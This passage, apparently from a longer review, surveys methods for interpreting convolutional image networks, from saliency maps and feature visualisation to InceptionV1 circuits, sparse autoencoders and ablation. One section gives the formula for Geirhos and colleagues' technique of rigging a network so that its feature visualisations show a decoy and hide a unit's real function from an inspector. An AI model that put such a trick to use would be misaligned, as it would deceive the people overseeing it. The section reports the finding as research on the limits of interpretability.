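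Small kernels are important because a random filter can differ from a small patch in only a few ways. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3×3 filters on three colour channels are enough for a fairly accurate reconstruction. In their experiments, 256 random 7×7 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even on a smaller image.

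The proof does not cover trained networks, where the weights are no longer random. For those, Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers remove some patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation reconstructs the rest. They support this with three tests on a trained VGG16:

- For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and compared the two pictures. The gradient pictures differed much more than those from guided backpropagation or the deconvnet.
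- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed greatly, but the other two hardly changed.
- They replaced the trained weights of the fully connected layers with random ones. The guided picture stayed almost the same, although these layers contain most of VGG16's parameters.

The five-pixel example shows one reason for this. If a second class uses the weights 2, −5, 4 and −1, its guided picture is (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0), which looks identical to the first class's once both are scaled for display. The two classes' gradient pictures, (−3, 5, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 7, −5, 0, 0), still differ after scaling.

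### Randomising the weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained InceptionV3 with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output down to the first layer, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

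Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, did not change even when every weight was randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once. The outline remains because the method multiplies by the image, so on handwritten digits, where the background is zero, the map is zero everywhere outside the digit, regardless of the weights.

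In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, so someone looking at the map might have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed with an edge detector, which also produces convincing outlines but uses no information about the network. To show why convolution favours edges, they analyse a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes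 with it, so the outline appears even if the filter is random.

Passing these tests is a low bar. A map of random noise that changed with the weights would pass as well.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended guided backpropagation by arguing that the tests had used unsuitable tasks. If a picture contains only a digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and the method may highlight it even with a random network. Similar maps from trained and random networks are then weak evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which part of the image was irrelevant. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. They trained a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted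 only the espresso with the trained network, but highlighted both photographs with a random one.

So guided backpropagation does depend on the trained weights in some tasks. This fits Nie and colleagues' account, because the convolutional layers could have learned to remove patches of baboon before the rest of the photograph is reconstructed. The experiment does not show that the method can be used to distinguish the reasons for two answers from the same network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version. Researchers still use the test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new Transformer's layers to check that its maps change.

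### Making an image by optimisation

All the methods so far start with a photograph. Feature visualisation can start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to increase a unit's response. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $f(x)$ is the response to image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the procedure for training a network turned around, with the weights fixed and the image changing.

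Simonyan and colleagues made pictures of whole classes this way, with a penalty on large pixel values. They maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Without further restrictions, the result is mostly fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, relates these patterns to adversarial examples and suggests that strides and pooling are partly to blame, because they leave checkerboards in the gradient. The article describes three kinds of remedy, or regularisation:

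- Penalising fine detail, for example by blurring the image at each step. This also weakens real edges.
- Shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Using a model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the model of photographs.

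Changing how the optimiser represents the image also helps. Olah and colleagues adjust wave patterns of different sizes instead of individual pixels, and scale the patterns so that fine ones do not dominate. A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave pattern and changes only its phase. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the units that contribute to a network's answer.

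The argument for optimisation is that it can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it in photographs. If the photographs that activate a channel most strongly all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the channel responds to the dogs or the grass. An image optimised from noise should include grass only if grass increases the response.

A single optimised image can also mislead. An image optimised for one InceptionV1 channel showed eyes and downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated the channel supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another channel, the varied images showed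 cats, foxes and cars, so it was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to unrelated things.

The penalty compares how strongly pairs of channels respond together in each image. Pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, so Olah and colleagues used photographs to check their interpretations of the optimised images.

### Can people predict a response?

Hadji and Wildes observe that interpreting such pictures is subjective, and that the inventors of a method usually do the interpreting themselves. A fairer test is whether a picture helps someone else predict how a unit will respond.

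In 2021, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. Some people saw images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues, and others saw photographs. Both groups then had to choose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel.

| Images shown | Correct with several images | Correct with one image |
|---|---|---|
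| Optimised | 82% | 65% |
| Photographs | 92% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the optimised images helped, but photographs helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs, and experts showed the same preference as beginners. The test favoured photographs in one respect, because its questions were also about photographs. It also used only extreme responses, which are easier to predict than moderate ones.

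Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the claim that optimised images are better at revealing causes. They covered part of a photograph with a square in two different positions and asked people which position would change a unit's response more. People were right 60% of the time without pictures to help them, 68% with optimised images, and 66% to 67% with other aids such as photographs. Optimised images therefore had no clear advantage, even on the task that should have suited them best. In 2023, the same group compared nine networks and found that larger, more modern ones were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

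These results undermine the idea that an optimised image gives a more reliable explanation by itself. The varied images of Olah and colleagues can still help someone who suspects that a channel responds to fur to form a new guess, which they can then test on photographs.

### Networks that produce misleading pictures

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can behave normally on photographs while its feature visualisations show something unrelated. Their method exploits the difference between photographs and the images that appear during optimisation. A simplified version replaces a unit's response $F$ with

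$$\max(0,\;F-Kc)+\max\big(0,\;D-K(1-c)\big)$$

where $D$ is the response of a decoy unit, $K$ is larger than any response, and $c$ comes from a small detector that gives 0 for photographs and 1 for optimised images. If $F$ is 5, $D$ is 2 and $K$ is 100, a photograph gives 5 + 0 = 5, the original response. An optimised image gives 0 + 2 = 2, so the optimiser climbs towards whatever excites the decoy. Someone could use this to hide what a unit does from an inspector who relies on such pictures.

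Geirhos and colleagues also found a milder form of the problem in unaltered networks, even though ordinary training seems to have no reason to build such a detector. Optimised images and photographs produce very different activity inside these networks. Geirhos and colleagues proved that feature visualisation can reliably describe only a very restricted set of functions, because knowing a function's highest point reveals little about its values elsewhere. They suggest building networks with a structure that makes the pictures more trustworthy.

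### From one image to a distribution of images

Looking for images that leave the response unchanged can reveal more about the rest of the function. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ from a unit's preferred image but activate it just as strongly, which shows what the unit ignores. The search succeeded in 67% of runs for units in one of ResNet50's hidden layers but only 27% in a deeper one. In a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes, the corresponding rates were 88% and 89%.

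Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single best image with a random sample from a distribution. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ is the unit's response, they sample from

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the response counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0$, the samples are ordinary images. Raising $\beta$ favours images that activate the unit, but rare kinds of image remain rarer than common ones with the same response.

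For example, suppose 90% of images give a response of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. In a collection of all images with a response of at least 1, nine in ten would be weak examples with a response of exactly 1. Pure optimisation would show only an image with a response of 2. Sampling with $\beta=2$ gives about 43% images with a response of 0, 32% with 1 and 26% with 2, which is enough of each to see how the images change as the response grows.

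Zhou and colleagues prove that this distribution is at least as close to natural images as one with a strict cut-off and the same average response. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the distribution is defined as the closest one with that average. Drawing samples from it is difficult in practice, so they use a diffusion model and push each denoising step slightly towards a higher response.

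The new method was tested on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model. It made images for 100 features instead of single channels. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity using a large dictionary of features. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that searches for text prompts for an image generator. Two AI raters also preferred the new method.

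Nobody in the study rated the most activating photographs, although these had beaten optimised images in the earlier tests. Raters also judged whether the images seemed to share an idea, which is easier than predicting a response. The diffusion model again makes it unclear what comes from the network and what comes from the model of photographs, a question raised in 2017. Zhou and colleagues accept that the diffusion model may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Sampling is also slower than optimisation.

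*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines pictures with a prediction test. For each feature, it shows images with high and low activation, and reconstructions of an image after turning the feature up or down. An AI model describes the feature in one sentence, and this description is tested by using it to predict which of two new images activates the feature more. The reconstructions give evidence about the feature's effects, which activating images alone cannot provide.

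### The same pictures from different computations

Even a perfect set of pictures would not show how a network computes a response. Suppose one network calculates a value $a$ directly, and another calculates it as $\max(0,a)-\max(0,-a)$, the combination of two ReLUs discussed earlier with frozen patterns. The same photographs produce the highest activation in both networks, and covering part of an image has the same effect. The gradients agree wherever $a$ is nonzero, so optimisation leads to the same images, and the distribution proposed by Zhou and colleagues is also identical. None of these methods can distinguish the two networks, because they use only the relation between the image and the response.

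Guided backpropagation can give different pictures for the two networks. If $a$ is −3, for example, it gives a blank picture for the second network, because it discards the negative value passed back through the active ReLU. But a blank picture does not show the subtraction either.

Pictures can therefore support a claim such as "this channel responds to dog fur", especially if someone has tested it on new photographs or altered images. They do not show whether the channel combines separate detectors for colour and texture, or which weights it uses to do so. Finding that out requires following the connections between channels.

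## Tracing signals from channel to channel

We could not interpret an edge kernel deep inside VGG16 without knowing what its input channel responds to. A kernel's weights start to make sense once we have good descriptions of both its input and output channels. If the input channel responds to fur and the output channel to dogs' heads, the weights show where fur raises the output channel's response and where it lowers it.

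In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI defined a circuit as a small set of channels and the weights between them. They studied InceptionV1 and argued that a person can read many of its circuits as step-by-step procedures.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that one layer has three channels, which mark short lines that rise, stay level or fall from left to right. A filter in the next layer has these weights at three neighbouring positions:

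```
                  left   middle   right

 rising lines       1       0      -1
 level lines        0       1       0
 falling lines     -1       0       1
```

An arch rises, levels off and falls, so it gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A long level line gives 1, and a bowl gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a bias of −1, the ReLU outputs 2 for the arch and 0 for the other two shapes. The filter detects arches, but we only know this because the rows have labels.

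### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-studied circuit in a convolutional network works much like this arch detector. Ten channels in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Mixed3b is the network's fifth layer if each group of parallel filters counts as one layer. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) write in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand these ten channels in a week but spent months on them.

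The researchers first checked that the channels respond to curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups, such as "curve" and "unrelated", without seeing how strongly one of the channels had responded to them. Nearly all the images with the strongest responses showed curves. But strong responses are rare, and the channel outputs zero about 89% of the time. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's activity. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because a closer look often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

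Drawn curves gave a cleaner test. Some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing their colour had little effect on the response, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature could alter it greatly.

The main inputs to these channels are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the fourth layer. A 5×5 grid of weights links each simpler curve detector to each full one. When the two have the same preferred orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve, so the filter detects a small piece of curve at each point along it. When their preferred orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation, so an explanation of one detector covers most of the other nine.

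The OpenAI group tested its explanation by building the circuit by hand, like the researchers who designed a pulse-measuring network. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built detectors with the learned ones by showing both the same drawn curves. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations, although the hand-built detectors worked less well with colour and texture.

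The rebuilt circuit is good evidence that the explanation describes a working way to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else with these weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the learned detectors have many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

The same article describes a longer circuit for dogs' heads. Over three layers, one group of channels responds to heads facing left and a mirrored group responds to heads facing right. Each group lowers the other's response. Later channels combine the two groups' outputs and respond to a head facing either way.

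### Showing weights across several layers

A filter with hundreds of kernels is too large to inspect in full, so researchers usually look at the kernels with the largest weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) label each kernel with a feature visualisation of its input channel. They compare this to giving the variables in a program meaningful names.

Sometimes the most informative connection skips a layer. InceptionV1 often squeezes its channels into a much smaller number before a large convolution, and these in-between channels are hard to describe. Voss and colleagues therefore multiply the weights on either side to get "expanded weights":

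$$W_{o,i}=\sum_m w_{o,m}*w_{m,i}$$

Here $i$ is the earlier channel, $o$ is the later one, and $m$ runs over the channels in between. The star stands for combining two kernels into one, so two 3×3 kernels give a 5×5 kernel.

Expanded weights can make the connections between channels easier to understand. One channel in the fifth layer has strong weights from five channels that compare colour with its absence. The expanded weights from the third layer show that these five channels together check for a lack of colour in the centre of the patch.

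The calculation leaves out the ReLUs, which can completely hide a connection. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond when fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Let $a$ be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. If one intermediate channel computes $\max(0,a)$, another computes $\max(0,-a)$, and the boundary detector adds them, the result is $|a|$. Fine texture on the left has a weight of 1 through one channel and −1 through the other, so its expanded weight is 0, even though it can strongly activate the detector. Calculating the gradient for a particular image avoids the cancellation, but the result holds only for images that activate the same ReLUs.

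Picking the largest weights is also risky, because Voss and colleagues do not know how much of a network's behaviour depends on the many small ones.

### Several meanings in one channel

Polysemantic channels are a more serious obstacle, because reading weights this way requires a clear label for each channel. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single kernel between them stands for 25 possible connections.

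"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that some channels respond to unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channel values, and several features share each channel. The paper's main example is a car detector in the eighth layer, which looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. It had already separated cars from dogs by then, so a failure to tell them apart cannot explain the mixture.

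Here is how two channels can carry three features. Fur sets the channels to (1, 0), a wheel sets them to (0, 1), and sky sets them to (1, 1). Three filters in the next layer try to recover the features:

| In the image | Channels | Fur: max(0, c₁ − c₂) | Wheel: max(0, c₂ − c₁) | Sky: max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sky | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
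| Fur and wheel | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both channels are polysemantic, but the next layer recovers each feature perfectly when only one is present. When fur and a wheel appear together, they produce the same activations in the two channels as sky does. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, as Olah and colleagues suggest for cars and dogs.

The sky filter needs the ReLU because a plain weighted sum that gives 0 for fur and 0 for a wheel must also give 0 for (1, 1), so it could never detect sky. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more generally that networks use nonlinearities to limit interference between features. It also notes that making a layer's values larger can switch later units on or off. In the example, fur at double strength gives (2, 0), and the sky filter wrongly outputs 1.

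Features interfere with one another far less in a large layer than in two channels. A layer with 512 channels has only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but a vast number that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%.

### Random mixtures of channels

If features are directions, the individual channel may not be the right thing to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, raised this doubt before anyone had traced circuits in InceptionV1. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units in a high layer. Then they did the same for random mixtures, by finding the images $x$ with the largest values of

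$$\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the value of unit $i$ and the $v_i$ are random numbers.

The images that scored highest on a random mixture of units had as much in common as those that scored highest on a single unit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the highest-scoring images for one mixture were digits with a rounded stroke at the top. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of values, not in individual units. But they judged the similarity by eye and looked only at the highest-scoring images, which they admit do not explain how a unit behaves on the rest.

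*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether single units match known concepts better than mixtures of units do. It used labelled images to measure how well the area where a unit responds overlaps with the area showing a concept. It then applied a random rotation to AlexNet's units, which replaces each unit with a mixture but keeps all the information. The number of interpretable units fell significantly, and for most concepts the original units matched better than the mixtures.

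A single channel is usually a better starting point than a random mixture of channels, probably in part because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. But carefully chosen mixtures may still be clearer than single channels, and sparse autoencoders are one way to look for them.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder takes the list $x$ of all channel values at one position in an image and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

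$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty on the total activity keeps most features at zero, as in the sparse coding described earlier, but here a small network computes the activities in a single step.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the description with the lowest total activity. In the two-channel example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. Describing (1, 1) as fur plus a wheel requires a total activity of 2, while describing it as sky requires only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore represents (1, 1) as sky, which is wrong when the image shows a furry animal beside a wheel.

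In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoders had twice as many features as channels in the first layer and eight times as many in the fourth and fifth. Gorton sampled the channel values at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large values because most positions show background, and trained each autoencoder on five billion of these samples.

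Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps between the orientations that the ten curve channels covered. Gorton's dictionary contained curve features that matched the known channels, plus others that filled several of the gaps. The features also separated signals that some channels had mixed. For example, a channel that had seemed to prefer boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

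A channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations was harder to separate. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was the autoencoder's mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. Gorton chose these examples and does not claim to have shown systematically that most features are clearer than channels.

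### Features in the later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to the sixth to tenth layers to find out whether their parallel branches specialise. These autoencoders kept only the 32 most active features at each position instead of using a penalty. Each dictionary had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, and each autoencoder trained on about a billion lists of values.

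In the seventh and eighth layers, many features of the 5×5 branch responded to animals in a particular pose or position, while in the ninth and tenth they tended to respond to particular species. Colour features in the ninth layer relied heavily on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animals' faces, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

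The evidence for specialisation is mixed. Bozoukov assigns the face feature to the 5×5 branch because that branch holds about 40% of the feature's "total norm". The branch has 64 of the eighth layer's 512 channels, so a random direction would have 12.5% of its squared length in the branch, or about 35% of its length. If the 40% refers to length, it is barely above chance. The paper also gives examples rather than a full catalogue.

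### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Another approach separates a channel's meanings inside the network. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if a channel responds to two unrelated things, different channels in the previous layer should be responsible for each. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. For each of these classes, they calculated how much every channel in the previous layer contributed on average to channel 1660's response. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, and they call a channel polysemantic when this value is below 0.5.

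They then replaced the channel with three copies. One copy drops the inputs used mainly for cauliflowers, another drops those used mainly for clocks, and a remainder copy drops both. The network adds the first two copies and subtracts the remainder, because the inputs in the remainder are included in both of the others. This leaves the network's answers unchanged. For example, suppose that in a photograph of a clock, the clock inputs contribute 6, the cauliflower inputs 0 and all others 1. The copies give 7, 1 and 1, and 7 + 1 − 1 = 7, the same as the original channel.

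Hesse and colleagues did this for every channel in the layer that met their definition, and measured the average response of each copy as a percentage of the original response:

| Photographs of | Copy for first class | Copy for second class | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The copies separate the two classes well. However, the method uses class labels to find meanings, so it may work less well in early layers, where channels respond to lines and textures that many classes share. It also handles only two meanings at a time and does not reassemble a feature spread over several channels.

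### Do dictionary features belong to the network?

Hesse and colleagues object that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network and does not explain its individual channels. The approximation matters most when researchers use features to change a network's behaviour, because replacing a layer's values with the autoencoder's version introduces errors of its own. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids this with an edit of the form

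$$h'=h-D(z-\tilde z)$$

where $h$ is the layer's original output, $D$ is the dictionary, and $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the feature activities before and after the edit. Only the change passes through the dictionary, so whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place.

It is still unclear whether the features are the right ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same language model and data, but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features in one large case. Gorton compared different penalties but not different random starts, and Bozoukov compared neither, so we do not know how stable the InceptionV1 features are. The double-curve feature shows that a feature's strength can depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

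Thomas Heap and colleagues, whom Hesse and colleagues cite, found that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable features from Transformers with random weights. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the data, even if the network learned nothing about them. Randomisation tests exposed the same problem in some saliency maps.

Weights are also harder to interpret when features are combinations of channels. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so no ReLU acts directly on a feature that combines twenty channels. Voss and colleagues raise this problem for any method that replaces channels with combinations of them.

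Testing a feature's effects is more convincing than looking at its appearance. Baker looks for features that represent a given object in an image generator, then checks whether turning them down removes the object from a picture and adding them inserts it. These features come from a Transformer block, though, not from convolutional channels. Much of the field has also moved to Transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews work on tracing circuits and features mainly in Transformers, and includes other designs only where they are relevant to the methods. One exception is the 2026 study described earlier that made images for 100 features of a convolutional DINOv3.

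### Finding the channels behind one answer

A full description of every channel may be unnecessary if the aim is to explain a single answer. In 2018, Yulong Wang and colleagues proposed finding a "critical routing path", a small set of channels that is enough to give the network's answer for one image. Their method multiplies each channel by an adjustable number, or gate, and keeps the network's weights fixed. It then minimises

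$$\mathcal L\big(f(x),f_\lambda(x)\big)+\gamma\sum_j\lambda_j,\qquad\lambda_j\ge0$$

where $f(x)$ is the original answer, $f_\lambda(x)$ is the answer with the gates in place, $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours small gates. Channels whose gates fall to zero drop out. In VGG16, this removed about 87% of the network for a given photograph and preserved the prediction. Images from different classes had different paths.

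Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that a small network with the same answer need not work the way the original did. Suppose that, for some image, channels $a$ and $b$ are both 2, and the rest of the network computes

$$p=\max(0,a),\qquad q=\max(0,b-a),\qquad \text{output}=p+q$$

The original network has $p=2$ and $q=0$, so its output of 2 comes from $a$. If we remove $a$, $p$ falls to 0 and $q$ rises to 2. The output is still 2, but it now comes through $q$.

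To test the worst case, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning procedure that never removes inactive units. When they used it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to reduce VGG16 to a tenth of its units, about 69% of the remaining units had originally been inactive. With Wang's method, the share was about 8% when all the gates started at 1. The 69% therefore shows what pruning can produce while preserving the network's answer, not what a reasonable method usually produces.

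Khakzar and colleagues instead rank units by their contribution to the original answer. One version multiplies each unit's value by the output's gradient with respect to that value to estimate the effect of setting the unit to zero. Another applies integrated gradients, described earlier, to units instead of pixels. An inactive unit contributes nothing in either version, so it cannot enter the path. Khakzar and colleagues also prove that the resulting path behaves as a linear filter for small changes to the image, and they use the path's gradient as a saliency map.

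Ruling out inactive units can miss channels that matter because they are inactive. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-and-white detector in which almost all the large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. It responds to a grey photograph mainly because those colour detectors are inactive, yet a ranking by contribution gives them a score of zero.

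### Removing channels

Researchers can test a circuit more directly by ablation, which means setting a channel to zero and running the network again. If one of the dog-head channels detects heads that face right, removing it should mainly affect how the network classifies animals facing right. Olah reports that the network misclassified such animals after the ablation.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applied the test to many units. Removing a single unit hardly changed a network's overall accuracy but could seriously reduce it for particular classes. An average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes can therefore hide what a unit does. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly found that units for particular visual concepts matter for certain types of scene.

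A channel can matter even if removing it has little effect, because another may take over. In the example with $p$ and $q$, removing $a$ leaves the output at 2, although $a$ had produced all of it. Removing $b$ alone also changes nothing, but removing both gives 0. Testing every pair of channels in a layer of 512 would take 130,816 runs per image, and testing every larger group quickly becomes impossible. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about the circuit to choose which channels to remove together.

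### How much people have explained

InceptionV1 is the convolutional network whose channels people have described most thoroughly. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 channels "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 channels, so the estimate implies that the group understood roughly 2,150 of the other 9,000, or about a quarter.

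The group used its own standard for "quite well". *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the early channels into families, but warns that some are grouped only for convenience and that many channels were studied for only a few minutes. The autoencoder studies add examples in ten of the layers but don't give a new total.

Describing a channel is also easier than explaining the weights that produce it. The hand-built curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, about 1% of InceptionV1's roughly five million. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, so some of the work may carry over to other networks, but they call this evidence anecdotal. In the talk, Olah said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and challenged the field to explain one fully.
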